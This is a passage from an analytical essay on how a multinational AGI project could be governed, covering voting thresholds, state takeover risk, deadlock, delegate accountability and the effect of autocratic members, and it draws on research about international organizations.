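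INTELSAT, the satellite consortium on which MacAskill models his plan, eventually adopted a voting rule that avoids both extremes. Under its permanent agreement of 1971, no governor on the board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. If the board could not agree unanimously, a substantive decision needed either two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, however many votes they held. In an AGI project with this rule, China's vote would matter, but China and the United States would need at least two partners to pass anything. The United States could not block a decision alone either, since three other governors would also have to withhold their support. However, the United States would have to give up the 52 percent share that MacAskill gave it because he thought it would accept nothing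 less than a majority.

### A mixed board compared with a single country

Counting votes shows who could seize the project, but not how likely anyone is to try. Forethought argues that a coalition insures against a bad leader, partly because the median democratic leader is less likely to want autocracy than one picked at random. This argument works for a board whose members have equal votes, because the median member decides a majority vote. If one country has 52 percent of the votes, its leader alone settles ordinary decisions, and the coalition adds no protection on them.

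A simple example shows what equal votes can do. All the probabilities in it are assumed. Nine members have one vote each and decide by majority, so five leaders who want to use the project to seize power can do so. Each democratic leader has a 5 percent chance of wanting this, each authoritarian leader has a 50 percent chance, and the leaders' wishes are independent of one another. For nine democracies, the chance that at least five want it is

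$$P = \sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{9-k} \approx 0.003\%$$

Replacing three of the democracies with autocracies raises the chance of a successful takeover to about 0.5 percent. In most successful takeovers, all three autocrats want to take over and at least two of the six democratic leaders join them. A takeover is about 150 times as likely on the mixed board as on the democratic one, but a tenth as likely as under a single democracy, where the chance is 5 percent.

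| Autocracies among nine members | Chance of a takeover with five votes needed | Chance with six votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.0008% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 0.8% |

In this example, the board becomes more dangerous than a single democracy once autocracies hold five of the nine seats, enough to act without help. If the board requires six votes instead of five, it is safer than one democracy even with five autocracies. A higher threshold can make up for some authoritarian members, although the figures depend entirely on the assumed 5 and 50 percent.

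Under the same assumed figures, leaving out the founders' rule would greatly raise the risk of misuse in MacAskill's plan if China owned the 23 percent. With the draft treaty as written, the American and Chinese leaders could misuse a major decision by themselves, and the chance that both would want to is 5 percent times 50 percent, or 2.5 percent. With the founders' rule, the American president and the leaders of five of the other eight founders would all have to want it, and the chance falls below one in a million.

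These figures, like the formula $0.2^n$ for a coalition of democracies, treat the leaders as independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1 percent chance of a worldwide authoritarian turn in which every leader, democratic or not, has a 50 percent chance of wanting to seize the project. Five or more of the nine would then want to seize it half the time. This adds half a percentage point to each board's risk, raising the democratic board's from 0.003 to about 0.5 percent and that of the board with three autocracies from 0.5 to about 1 percent. The case for a purely democratic board is therefore much weaker if democracies tend to fail together, because the difference in risk shrinks from 150-fold to twofold.

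### Whether would-be usurpers would cooperate

The example also exaggerates the danger by counting any five leaders who want to seize the project as a winning team. Leaders who each want to rule alone have conflicting goals, and each has to worry about what the others will do after they win.

The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) study this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. In their model, each member of a group has a certain amount of power, and any coalition with more than half of the group's total can throw the others out. Each member wants to stay in the ruling coalition and hold as large a share of its power as possible. No court or outside force can enforce a promise, so a coalition that has thrown out its opponents may then throw out some of its own members.

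If three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two of them hold more than half of the total of 12 and could remove the third. But the stronger of the two would then hold more than half of the remaining power and could remove the weaker. Foreseeing this, the weaker partner refuses to join. The three therefore hold one another in check without trust or enforcement. By contrast, a member that starts with more than half of the total power can remove the others immediately, without help.

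The strongest member is not always safe. Suppose a fourth member with a power of 10 joins the other three, who have 12 between them. The original members can safely unite to throw out the newcomer, because they know they will still hold one another in check afterwards.

Mixing regimes does not change this logic, because the model depends on how much power members have, not on how they came to office. Three ambitious autocrats with powers of 3, 4 and 5 would be as deadlocked as three ambitious presidents. The danger in the probability example is therefore smaller, because not every group of five would-be usurpers could agree to act. But if the votes in MacAskill's plan were the only source of power, the United States would hold more than half, and under the model it would rule alone on ordinary decisions.

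In this model, a supermajority rule protects members from a simple majority, but it can also protect members who join forces to expel another from being expelled by each other. Suppose members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 now need more than two-thirds of the total power to expel anyone. The two strongest have 9 of the 12 and can still expel the weakest. The member with 5 would then have only 56 percent of the pair's power, too little to expel its partner. This makes the pair stable, so both members have good reason to form it.

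The United States and China could make a deal to push the others out. If voting shares were a fair measure of power, the United States would then hold 52 of the remaining 75 points, or about 69 percent. That is just over two-thirds, so the United States could then push China out too. A Chinese leader who understood this would refuse the deal.

A deal between the United States and China is more plausible than it looks from the voting shares alone, because both countries also have power outside the board. China has nuclear weapons and its own AI industry, and would keep both if the United States took away its votes. If the two countries are roughly equal in real power, neither can discard the other and their pact is stable. The equal partnership that Goldstein and Salib propose would have this kind of stability from the start.

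Power is fixed in the model, but AGI could change it quickly. If the member with a power of 5 gained privileged use of the system and rose to 8, it would have more power than the other two combined, ending the balance. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States, and Forethought worries that the country might take over the data centers once AGI exists. The kill switches and divided weights in Forethought's plan are meant to provide the enforcement that the model leaves out. In *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the plan, Forethought doubts that Washington would accept the shared switches and suggests instead that each founder own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. A betrayed founder could then reduce the usurper's computing power but not stop the system.

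The model is also of little use for analyzing a pact among rulers to leave one another alone at home, because such a pact doesn't require throwing anyone out. The rulers are not competing for the same prize, so they have no reason to fear that a partner will turn on them later. Three autocracies on a nine-member board would need only two more votes to relax a limit on domestic use, and they could offer support on another issue in return.

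### Deadlock

Voting rules that make the project harder to misuse also make it harder for the board to do anything else. A higher threshold leaves fewer states at risk of being outvoted on something they care about, but requires more of them to agree before the board can act. *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) concludes that all the major voting systems are unsatisfactory in some way, mainly because combining efficient decisions with protection for members is a hard intellectual problem. According to Forethought's summary, the paper also predicts that members with similar interests will accept lower thresholds. Members of a board that mixes democracies and autocracies would presumably want higher ones, which would make deadlock more likely.

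Decisions quickly become harder to pass as the required number of votes rises. On a nine-member board with equal votes, half of all possible combinations of members can pass a decision if it takes five votes. That share falls to about 25 percent with six votes, 9 percent with seven, and one combination in 512 with unanimity. Petróczy finds a similar pattern at the IMF, where raising the threshold from 50 to 60 percent would cut the share of winning combinations from about half to about 20 percent. Real boards negotiate before they vote, so they agree more often than these figures imply, but a higher threshold still creates more ways for a proposal to fail.

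The United Nations Security Council shows how vetoes could deadlock a mixed board. A resolution needs nine of its 15 members and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France, which Forethought describes as "gridlock by default". ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, is closer to a joint AGI project because its members are building something expensive together. China, Russia, India and the United States sit on its council with Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The EU has about 45 percent of the votes, but the budget, the choice of director-general and the admission of new members all need unanimity. So governments that distrust one another can build a machine together even when each can block major decisions. But a year's delay in the budget would do more harm to an AGI project with a rival a few months behind than to a fusion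 reactor.

Deadlock can also preserve the original distribution of votes. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6 percent in 2000 to 17.7 percent in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), yet China has only about 6 percent of the votes at the IMF. Changing the shares takes 85 percent of the votes, and the United States holds more than 15 percent, so it can block any change. An AGI project could open such a gap much faster if some members' economies grew far more quickly than others'. The members that had gained most would then resent their small share of the votes, and those that had gained least might veto any attempt to increase it.

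The harm from a deadlock depends on what happens when the board fails to decide. If a model stays switched off until two-thirds approve it, a blocked vote means delay, which may be what a cautious member wants. Blocking a fix to a system already in use is much worse. Forethought's plan requires a supermajority both to deploy a model and to change the limits on its goals, so a minority that could prevent a reckless launch could also prevent a repair. It would be safer to require many votes to start or expand a system and only a few to pause it. An authoritarian member could then stop the others from rushing ahead but couldn't keep a dangerous system running. It could also threaten a pause to extract concessions, so pauses would need a time limit.

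The original satellite agreement had such a limit on vetoes. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) required 14 kinds of decision to have support from members whose combined votes exceeded the largest member's by at least 12.5 points, so the United States needed some European support. But if 60 days passed without agreement on certain budgets, contracts or launches, the margin fell to 8.5 points, which the United States could reach without any European votes. The Europeans could therefore delay those decisions for two months but not prevent them. A similar rule in an AGI project would only let other members slow the United States down, but two months might be worth having, since Forethought thinks that pauses of even a few months could be hugely valuable once AI begins to speed up its own development.

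## Who a delegate answers to: democratic and autocratic governments as principals

Whether a vote on the board belongs to China or Canada, a delegate casts it on instructions from a government that has to keep the support of some group of people. Political scientists call someone who acts for another an agent, and the person or group they act for a principal. A delegate's principals are the government that sent them and whoever can remove that government. Agents usually know more about their own actions than their principals do, and may want different things. How well an agent serves a principal depends on whether the principal can find out what the agent did and punish them before it is too late.

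An AGI project would link several of these relationships in a chain, from a country's public or ruling circle down to the engineers who train the model.

| Link | Who can find out what happened | Who can punish, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| Public or ruling circle to government | Democracy: voters, through the press, legislature and courts. Autocracy: mostly the ruler's inner circle | Democracy: voters, usually within four or five years, and sometimes courts or legislatures sooner. Autocracy: the inner circle, at any time but at great personal risk |
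| Government to delegate | Both: ministers and their diplomats, within hours | Democracy: ministers can recall a delegate at once, but need a court to imprison one. Autocracy: the ruler can do either at once |
| Delegates to board | Both: other members see the votes but not the instructions | Both: other members can outvote a delegate but not replace one |
| Board to project staff | Both: the board, as far as it understands the technical work | Both: the board can have staff dismissed within days, once it notices a problem |

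Democratic and autocratic governments differ most at the top of the chain of delegation. Further down, an autocrat may well have more control over a delegate, since no legislature or newspaper competes for the delegate's attention and the penalty for disobedience is worse. A Chinese delegate could therefore be more faithful than a Canadian one, but to a much smaller group of people.

Under any regime, the weakest link could be the one between the board and the staff. Nobody can read a model's values directly from its weights, so a board that votes on those values depends on the staff to train them into the model and report honestly on the result. *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) notes that states that delegate tasks to an independent staff can lose control of it, sometimes because a powerful member colludes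 with the staff. In MacAskill's plan, if the company that builds the model is American, the US government will probably hear about problems before the other members do.

### Whose support a leader needs

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that leaders want above all to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with some part in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the group within it whose support is enough to keep the leader in power. In a democracy the winning coalition is very roughly half of the voters, while in an autocracy it may be a few hundred generals, officials and relatives.

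A leader with resources *R* and a winning coalition of *W* people can give each of them *R* divided by *W*. If the leader has $100 million and needs 500 supporters, each can receive $200,000, which buys a good deal of loyalty. With 5 million supporters, each person's share falls to $20, and the leader does better by spending the money on something everyone can use, such as roads or vaccines.

*Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations* (Tallberg and Vikberg 2025) applies this reasoning to what governments want from one another. Democratic leaders look for gains that reach the typical voter. Autocratic leaders look for rewards they can pass to their supporters, such as profitable contracts, and for help with internal security, and they resist anything that promotes democracy or human rights. On an AGI board, a democratic delegate would probably press for cheap medical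 research, while an autocratic one would care more about who gets the construction contracts and the chips.

This is a crude picture. China's rulers also worry about growth and public health, because mass discontent could bring them down even without elections. The size of the winning coalition matters more than whether a country is labeled a democracy or an autocracy. India counts as an autocracy, but its government needs many millions of votes, so its delegate should behave more like a democratic one.

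If the theory is right, several small autocracies on the board could add to the American vote total instead of checking American power. If Washington offers $100 million of contracts for a vote, the offer is worth a great deal to a government that needs 500 supporters and very little to one that needs 5 million, so a small autocracy's vote is cheap. China is too big and too rich to buy this way, so its vote would be a more dependable check than those of five small monarchies.

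AGI could also shrink the winning coalition, because a government that controls AGI needs fewer people's cooperation. A delegate who answers to a broad public when the treaty enters into force might answer to a narrow circle a few years later, without any change in the constitution. Under selectorate theory, there would then be no reason to expect the delegate to keep acting like a democracy's representative.

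### Which organizations give up vetoes

If autocrats have more to fear from losing control, international organizations with many autocratic members should be slower to adopt majority voting or to give power to independent staff. Researchers have repeatedly looked for this pattern and mostly not found it. One team cited by Tallberg and Vikberg read roughly 400 founding treaties and found that organizations run by autocracies are legally similar to the rest, including in how they protect their staff.

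Tallberg and Vikberg suspected that earlier researchers had grouped together two kinds of organization. General-purpose organizations, such as the European Union or the African Union, can take up any problem their members face, while task-specific ones, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency or NATO, have a fixed purpose. An autocrat can safely accept majority voting in a body that only inspects reactors, but in a general-purpose organization the majority might later take up elections or human rights.

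The study covered 17 general-purpose and 23 task-specific organizations from 1950 to 2019, and compared each organization with itself over time as its democratic density rose or fell. It measured majority voting, the powers of independent staff and courts, and access for outsiders such as charities, companies and scientists. Across all 40 organizations, democratic density made no detectable difference to any of the three. In the general-purpose group, a rise of 0.1 in average electoral democracy was associated with more majority voting and more outside access. The increase in majority voting was roughly as large as a move from unanimity to a supermajority in drafting and passing the budget. The link with staff and court powers was also positive, but too uncertain to support a conclusion. The task-specific group showed no detectable link with any of the three measures.

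The Organization of American States is an example of the pattern. Many of its members became democratic in the 1980s, and in the 1990s they agreed that a supermajority could suspend any member whose elected government had fallen to a coup. The memberships of the Food and Agriculture Organization and the International Labour Organization also became more democratic, yet their voting rules barely changed. Tallberg and Vikberg acknowledge that all this evidence is correlational, because democracies are not randomly assigned to organizations. But the gap between the two groups persisted in 58 of the 62 alternative versions of the analysis.

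An AGI project would look task-specific on paper, because a treaty modelled on INTELSAT's would have governments build one technology under fixed rules. If members' willingness to accept majority votes depends on how the treaty words the project's purpose, admitting autocracies should make little difference to it.

An autocrat with good advisers would probably treat the project as a general-purpose organization, whatever the treaty's title. Autocrats fear that cooperation in such organizations will spread into areas that threaten the regime, and a system able to do nearly all economically useful work already reaches into most areas. For example, a vote on what the model may tell its users is also a vote on censorship. Forethought's plan is also deliberately open-ended, since it leaves the permanent terms for later, and the project would choose its members, as general-purpose organizations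 usually do.

If so, the correlation gives a rough idea of what to expect. If the nine founders in MacAskill's plan average 0.8 on the electoral index, adding China, at 0.07, would lower the average to about 0.73. In Tallberg and Vikberg's data, a fall of that size is associated with somewhat less than a step from supermajority voting back to unanimity on the budget. By comparison, the entire American decline in 2025 lowers the founders' average by only about 0.01. But a simple average gives the United States and New Zealand equal weight, which makes little sense when the United States has 52 percent of the votes.

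### Whether democratic promises are more credible

The usual reason for trusting a democracy to keep an agreement is that others at home can hold its leader to it. Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues (2025) lay out the argument in *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership*. Legislatures and courts make a commitment harder to cancel, elections reward leaders who deliver the gains from cooperation, and losing some sovereignty rarely threatens a democracy's whole system of government. If this is right, other states should be more willing to cooperate with democracies than with autocracies, and democracies should belong to more international organizations.

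Between 1816 and 2023, countries tended to join more international organizations as they became more democratic. When a country's electoral democracy score rose by 0.1, it gained about one membership. The average country belonged to 68 organizations in 2023. But when Fairley and colleagues analyzed each 11-year period separately, they found a strong link only just after the Second World War and from the mid-1970s to the early 1990s. They found no link for most other years, and in the 1870s the relationship was negative.

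Democracies had elections, courts and legislatures in the other decades too, so those institutions can't be the whole explanation. Fairley and colleagues think opportunity mattered more. After 1945 the winning democracies founded many organizations, and later the new democracies of southern Europe, Latin America and eastern Europe joined existing ones to make their own transitions harder to reverse. Since about 2000, autocracies have been joining at a similar rate. A project founded now would start in a period when whether a state is a democracy does little to predict its willingness to join international organizations.

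Joining a treaty is also a weak test of reliability, because a government can sign it and then ignore it. A partner in an AGI project would worry more about a government withdrawing from one.

### Who leaves

Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild studied 188 withdrawals from international organizations between 1945 and 2014. Withdrawals are rare, about one for every 860 years of membership. States left more often when an organization could bind them by majority vote, and democracies left more often than autocracies. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild attribute this to the same accountability that is supposed to make democracies reliable. Voters punish a government for accepting decisions they dislike, so a government that keeps losing votes abroad has a reason to leave. The researchers add that democracies react most strongly to majority voting when the other members are mostly autocracies, which would be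 a problem for an AGI board that includes both.

That last claim is weaker than it looks, because the main regression has no term that would let the effect of majority voting differ between regimes. In the model, majority voting multiplies every state's odds of leaving by about 2.2. The most democratic states start with odds about 3.3 times those of the least democratic, so the same multiplication produces a bigger absolute increase for them. The result for organizations full of autocracies arises in the same way. The regression supports the simpler findings that democracies quit more often and that majority voting makes members more likely to leave, but it can't show that democracies object to majority voting more than autocracies do.

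Other research conflicts with even the simpler findings. Fairley and colleagues found no consistent link between changes in a country's level of democracy and withdrawal from organizations. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, who compiled the data on withdrawals, summarize newer work in Good Authority, a political science publication. They now count 387 withdrawals by 127 countries up to 2022, and report that powerful organizations do not lose members more often. Populist leaders complain more but do not leave more often. States are more likely to leave when their preferences have moved away from those of the other members, or when their power is declining.

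The governments on a mixed board would have very different preferences from the start. Tallberg and Vikberg argue in *Autocratic and Democratic Clubs* that states seek out partners of their own regime type, and such differences are presumably part of the reason. The risk of a walkout would then come more from mixing regime types than from either type. About half of the states that leave an organization eventually return, but an AGI project could not wait for them as easily as a tourism body could. A member that left for three years might take its data centers with it and miss the period that mattered.

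### The American withdrawals of 2026

On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered every US government agency to leave or stop funding 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the United Nations system. The list includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and an institute that supports elections around the world. The reason given in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) is that these bodies no longer serve American interests. Trump did not ask Congress. According to the memorandum in the Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), he acted on a report from his secretary of state and after discussion with his cabinet.

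The number 66 somewhat overstates the break because, according to Good Authority, only six of the bodies are formal organizations with a treaty, at least three member states and their own secretariat. Six is still a lot for a country that had previously left 18 such organizations, and never more than two in a year. More exits followed, including one in September from GRECO, a European anti-corruption body that only Russia and Belarus had quit before, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026).

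Elections can reverse American commitments, as they have in climate policy. The United States joined the Paris Agreement under Obama, left under Trump, returned under Biden and left again under Trump. The second exit took effect on January 27, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). After the Democrats won the midterm elections in November, some people at the UN climate talks were looking ahead to another return after 2028, as Gelles and Friedman (2026) report in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*.

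The likelier problem with the United States is that it would stay in an AGI project and change its positions, not that it would leave. It has stayed in the United Nations, NATO and the World Bank, where it has a great deal of power, and it would have even more on a board where it held a majority of the votes. A new president would control those votes from inauguration day and could immediately reverse the previous president's position on every ordinary decision. Congress could make leaving harder by requiring its own consent, as it tried to do for NATO in 2023, but that wouldn't limit how a president instructs the delegate.

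Autocracies change leaders less often than democracies. Xi has led China since 2012, and the American presidency has changed parties three times since then. A partner could therefore negotiate with the same person for several years. But any promise Xi made would last only as long as he wanted to keep it. No Chinese court or legislature would stop him from breaking it, and foreigners would see little of the debate inside the party before he did.

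Autocrats also leave when an organization threatens their hold on power. The military rulers of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger decided to quit the Economic Community of West African States, a regional bloc, when it pressed them to hold elections. An autocracy might be a loyal member of an AGI project for years, then leave because the project's model freely answered questions about the ruler's family.

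### A president who disappeared

International organizations usually want their senior officials to serve all the members, not the country they come from. Meng Hongwei, however, remained a vice minister in China's Ministry of Public Security after he became president of Interpol, the international police organization, in 2016.

In September 2018 Interpol's president, Meng Hongwei, traveled to China and vanished. On October 5 Interpol said this was a matter for the French and Chinese authorities (Interpol, *Media statement concerning Mr Meng Hongwei*, 2018). The next day it formally asked China about his status (Interpol, 2018). On October 7 it received his resignation "with immediate effect", and a South Korean vice president took over (Interpol, *Media statement concerning the resignation of Mr Meng Hongwei*, 2018). Meng had about two years of his term left. A Chinese court later sentenced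 him to 13 and a half years in prison for taking more than $2 million in bribes (Los Angeles Times, *China sentences ex-boss of Interpol to 13 years for bribes*, 2020). His wife says the case was political.

Even if every charge was true, China removed the elected head of an international body in under three weeks without telling the organization or asking its members. Interpol's rules specified who should take over, but gave it no way to check whether Meng had resigned freely. Researchers found similar treaty protections in democratic and autocratic organizations, but these do little against this kind of power, because it is used on the person rather than the office.

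There is no public evidence that Meng defied instructions from Beijing, so his case doesn't show a government punishing an official for being too independent. His removal also didn't stop Interpol's work, since a German secretary general ran the organization from day to day. For an AGI project, the more important effect of such a removal would be on the officials who saw it happen. A Chinese board chair would know that ruling against Beijing on a close question could lead to prison, and every other delegate would know it too. Engineers with families in China could face the same pressure.

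A democracy can also end an official's career, and governments of all kinds pressure their nationals abroad. But a democratic government that wanted to jail the chair of an AGI board would ordinarily need a charge, a defense lawyer and an independent judge, and it would face questions from the press from the first day. A project could reduce the danger by giving its most sensitive jobs, such as chairing the board or controlling the kill switches, to people whose home governments can't easily detain them. In practice, this would exclude citizens of autocracies from those jobs, including some who had spent their lives opposing their rulers.

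### Secret instructions and the model's values

MacAskill's plan requires a two-thirds vote on the limits to the AI's goals, so delegates would bargain over them sentence by sentence. Each would arrive with instructions the others could not read. Democracies keep diplomatic instructions secret too, and an American delegate's orders on AGI would surely be classified.

Secrecy matters more for a model's values than for a budget, because the same sentence can serve opposite purposes. Suppose a delegate proposes that the model should obey the law of whatever country it is working in. A Dutch delegate might support this to protect privacy law, while a delegate from a monarchy where the ruler makes the law might support it so that the model would obey the ruler. Both could defend it in the same words, so the board could not tell from the debate which purpose had decided the vote.

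In a democracy, the truth about such instructions tends to come out eventually, through a leak, a legislative inquiry or a new government that opens the files, while in an autocracy it may never come out. But even in a democracy it may come out too late. An American president is on average about two years from the next presidential election, and Forethought takes seriously a scenario in which AI transforms its own development within months. Voters who learned in 2031 what their delegate had agreed to in 2029 could punish the party responsible, but might be unable to change a system that had been running ever since. For this kind of decision, the democratic advantage at the top of the chain could be very small.

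Publishing the proposed values months before the vote would restore some public scrutiny. Legislators, journalists and outside researchers could look for sentences that would mean something different under a dictator, and test whether a trial version of the model behaved as the text required. Citizens of authoritarian member states would gain less, because they could read the text but could not safely campaign against it.

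If the board publishes how each delegate voted, democratic publics can hold their governments to account, but an autocrat can also check that his delegate obeyed, and anyone who bought a vote can check that the seller delivered. A secret ballot would let a frightened delegate vote against the ruler's wishes, but it would also let an American delegate vote against the wishes of American voters without their knowing. A project could publish the votes on values, where the public has the strongest claim to know, and keep the ballot secret for urgent safety decisions, such as whether to pause a system that seems to be out of control. In those decisions, a delegate may need to act against orders from home.

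## What membership gives a repressive government at home

A seat on the board can help a ruler at home even if his delegate never wins a vote. Cottiero and Haggard (2022), in *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule*, describe three ways international organizations keep autocrats in power. They give members money and military support, help them act together against opponents who cross borders, and lend them legitimacy. A government that has never won a fair election can cite recognition abroad as proof of its competence.

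### What an AGI project could offer a ruler

Under Forethought's plan, members receive profits in proportion to what they invest, so membership makes a government richer only if the project earns more than the money would have earned elsewhere. Governments can also receive money without investing, from the tenth of the equity that Forethought reserves for countries in good standing, whether or not they are members. Those countries would split half of that tenth equally and the other half by population.

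If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and about 190 countries qualified, China would receive about $9 billion, or $6 per person. Eswatini, an absolute monarchy with about 1.2 million people, would receive about $270 million, which is $225 per person and around 5 percent of its economy. It would receive the same amount if its king were kept off the board. The plan does not specify who in each country gets the money, but the treasury is the obvious recipient.

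Members could also buy advanced chips, and a government that used them to run its ports and hospitals better could take credit for the resulting economic growth. It might equally be blamed if AI put many people out of work.

The project's security measures could help a repressive government pursue its opponents. To protect the model weights, members would have to share intelligence about hackers and spies. The government could add an exiled journalist to a shared list of suspects, and other members might then turn her away at the border or hand her over to that government without knowing why she was listed.

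The prestige would come mostly from a seat on the board. Forethought would give one to every country with more than 1 percent of the investment. In a trillion-dollar project, that would cost a little over $10 billion, which the larger Gulf wealth funds could easily afford. A monarchy with a few million citizens could then sit beside the United States and show the meeting on state television. The draft treaty also commits members not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries in good standing, which would protect the ruler from foreign interference as well as the population from invasion.

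### The company an autocracy keeps

Cottiero and Haggard tested whether autocracies become more repressive when they belong to organizations full of other autocracies. They followed 205 authoritarian governments in 103 countries from 1951 to 2010. They counted only regional organizations concerned with politics, economics or security, and left out narrow trade bodies such as the Union of Banana Exporting Countries.

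For each country and year, they took every organization the country belonged to and averaged the electoral democracy scores of the other members, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then averaged across the organizations and put a minus sign in front, so that a higher number means more autocratic company:

$$A_i = -\frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}\bar{d}_{k,-i}$$

Here $K_i$ is the number of organizations that country *i* belongs to, and $\bar{d}_{k,-i}$ is the average score of the other members of organization *k*. Liberia belonged to three such organizations in 2000, and its score was −3.569.

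Rulers who have no intention of liberalizing may seek out autocratic organizations, so membership could be associated with less liberalization without causing it. Cottiero and Haggard tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each government was to join deeply authoritarian organizations, then using a figure derived from that estimate as a control in the main analysis. They also compared each country with itself over time and controlled for income, growth, oil, military rule, the Cold War and the country's current democracy score.

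A rise of one standard deviation (1.87 points) in the score was associated with a fall in the country's own democracy score of 0.070 points after one year, 0.181 after three and 0.308 after five. The one-year result is statistically weak, and the five-year result is the strongest.

A drop of 0.308 points is about 0.03 on V-Dem's scale from 0 to 1. The United States' score fell by more than three times as much in 2025 alone. But an autocracy that starts at 0.2 is already near the bottom of the scale, so a drop of 0.03 could still mean a closed newspaper or a banned party.

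Two placebo tests make the result more convincing. These tests repeat the analysis where the supposed cause should have no effect, to see whether the method finds one anyway. The link disappeared when Cottiero and Haggard replaced the average with the score of the least authoritarian organization each country belonged to, and again when they studied democracies instead of autocracies. So belonging to organizations does not seem harmful in itself, and sharing them with autocracies does not seem to harm democracies.

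The correction for self-selection is harder to trust, because its estimated coefficient was 0.001 or less at every horizon. Committed autocrats may not seek out autocratic clubs as much as one would think, or the first step may have failed to identify them, since no dataset records a ruler's private plans.

The link also did not hold when Cottiero and Haggard weighted each co-member by the size of its economy. They think this is because democracies own so much of the world's wealth. The weighted version is arguably more relevant to an AGI project, since rich states would pay for it and have most of the votes. The remaining finding concerns the number of autocratic members, which matters less on a board where one country has 52 percent of the votes.

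In the same study, the results differed between two authoritarian great powers. Each standard deviation increase in the organizations a country shared with Russia was associated with a fall of 0.319 points in its democracy score over five years. For China, the same increase was associated with a rise of 0.255 points. These figures come from control variables and may reflect which countries joined which organizations and when. They are therefore poor evidence that sharing organizations with China is good for democracy, but they also don't support the idea that it is especially bad.

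One extra membership would also change the average very little. Take a monarchy in ten organizations whose other members average 3 out of 10. If it joins an AGI project whose members average 8, its score moves from −3 to about −3.45, and the five-year estimate implies a gain of 0.07 points on the ten-point scale. If the project's members average 2, the implied loss is under 0.02. Either effect would be too small to notice. An AGI project could noticeably strengthen or weaken a regime only by giving members far more than an ordinary regional organization does.

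### How autocrats help one another

Cottiero and Haggard also looked at the activities of 29 of the most authoritarian regional organizations. Twenty-four had agreements on police cooperation, 23 had anti-terrorism policies, 19 gave members grants or loans, and 12 had intervened militarily in a member state. Eighteen of the 29 engaged in more than five of the ten activities on the researchers' list.

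The European Union also has police cooperation and an anti-terrorism policy, so these counts do not prove repression. Whether such cooperation is repressive depends on whom the police pursue. In 2010 a representative of the World Uyghur Congress, an exile group that China regards as terrorist, tried to visit Kyrgyzstan and learned he was on a list of banned people. He went on to Kazakhstan, where officials detained him and told him he could not enter any country in the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security body that China helped to found. Such cooperation has limits, though, as Kyrgyzstan had periods of political opening while it was a member.

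When protesters challenged Bahrain's monarchy in 2011, Saudi troops entered the country in the name of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six monarchies. The council also promised Bahrain and Oman at least $10 billion each over ten years for housing and infrastructure.

Autocratic lenders seem to give more to authoritarian governments that face armed opposition. *International Financial Institutions and the Promotion of Autocratic Resilience* (Cottiero and Schneider, 2026) tracked 18 development banks and funds whose members were mostly autocracies for at least part of their history. The data cover loans and grants to 143 countries between 1967 and 2021. When armed conflict against an authoritarian government rose by one standard deviation, these lenders committed 42.3 percent more to it. Banks run by democracies showed no consistent pattern.

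The greater need for money in wartime would not by itself explain the increase. Democratic lenders did not respond in the same way, and Cottiero and Schneider found little sign that the autocratic lenders gave more to democracies in trouble. In Egypt, for example, the government faced protests over an economic crisis in 2022 and 2023, and the IMF held up part of a $3 billion rescue while it pressed for reforms that threatened the army's business interests. The Arab Monetary Fund lent Egypt $615.8 million in 2023 without requiring those reforms.

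### Elected members of the Security Council

Democracies also give autocrats money. Ten of the 15 seats on the UN Security Council go to elected members, who serve for two years and cannot immediately run again. *Selling Out on the UN Security Council* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2009) cites research finding that these countries receive 56 percent more American aid than others, presumably because the US government wants their votes. Under selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith helped develop, autocrats would spend such money on their supporters.

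They treated election to the council as close to a natural experiment, because in most of their tests a large population was the only reliable predictor of which countries won a seat. Poverty, aid and level of democracy did not reliably predict it. They compared each elected member with the four most similar countries by population, income and level of democracy, and measured changes from the year of the election to two years after the term ended.

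| Difference from similar countries after four years | Democracies | Non-democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person, percentage points | +0.7 (not significant) | −5.0 |
| Level of democracy, from 0 to 1 | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.055 |
| Restrictions on the press, from 0 to 100 | −0.2 (not significant) | +5.75 |

In non-democracies, a government's two years of importance were associated with slower growth and a more tightly controlled press. There was no clear effect in democracies.

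The finding on democracy is less solid than the finding on growth. Countries whose democracy had already been declining were more likely to win a seat, mostly because of several African cases. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith reply that African states generally take turns, so the decline can't have caused the election. That is reasonable, but a decline already under way could have continued anyway. When they compared countries only with others in the same region and year, the loss of growth remained, but the estimated loss of democracy for a full autocracy was 0.026, too small to distinguish from zero.

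The explanation is also in dispute. Bashir and Lim (2013), in *Misplaced Blame*, looked only at countries whose aid did not go up while they were on the council. Those countries did badly too, and non-democracies did worst, so extra aid can't fully explain the results. Perhaps a government with a seat worries less about international punishment and behaves worse, or perhaps countries headed for trouble are more likely to be elected for some unidentified reason. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2013), in *Aid*, answered that aid is only one kind of "easy money". Loans can also let a leader pay supporters without raising taxes.

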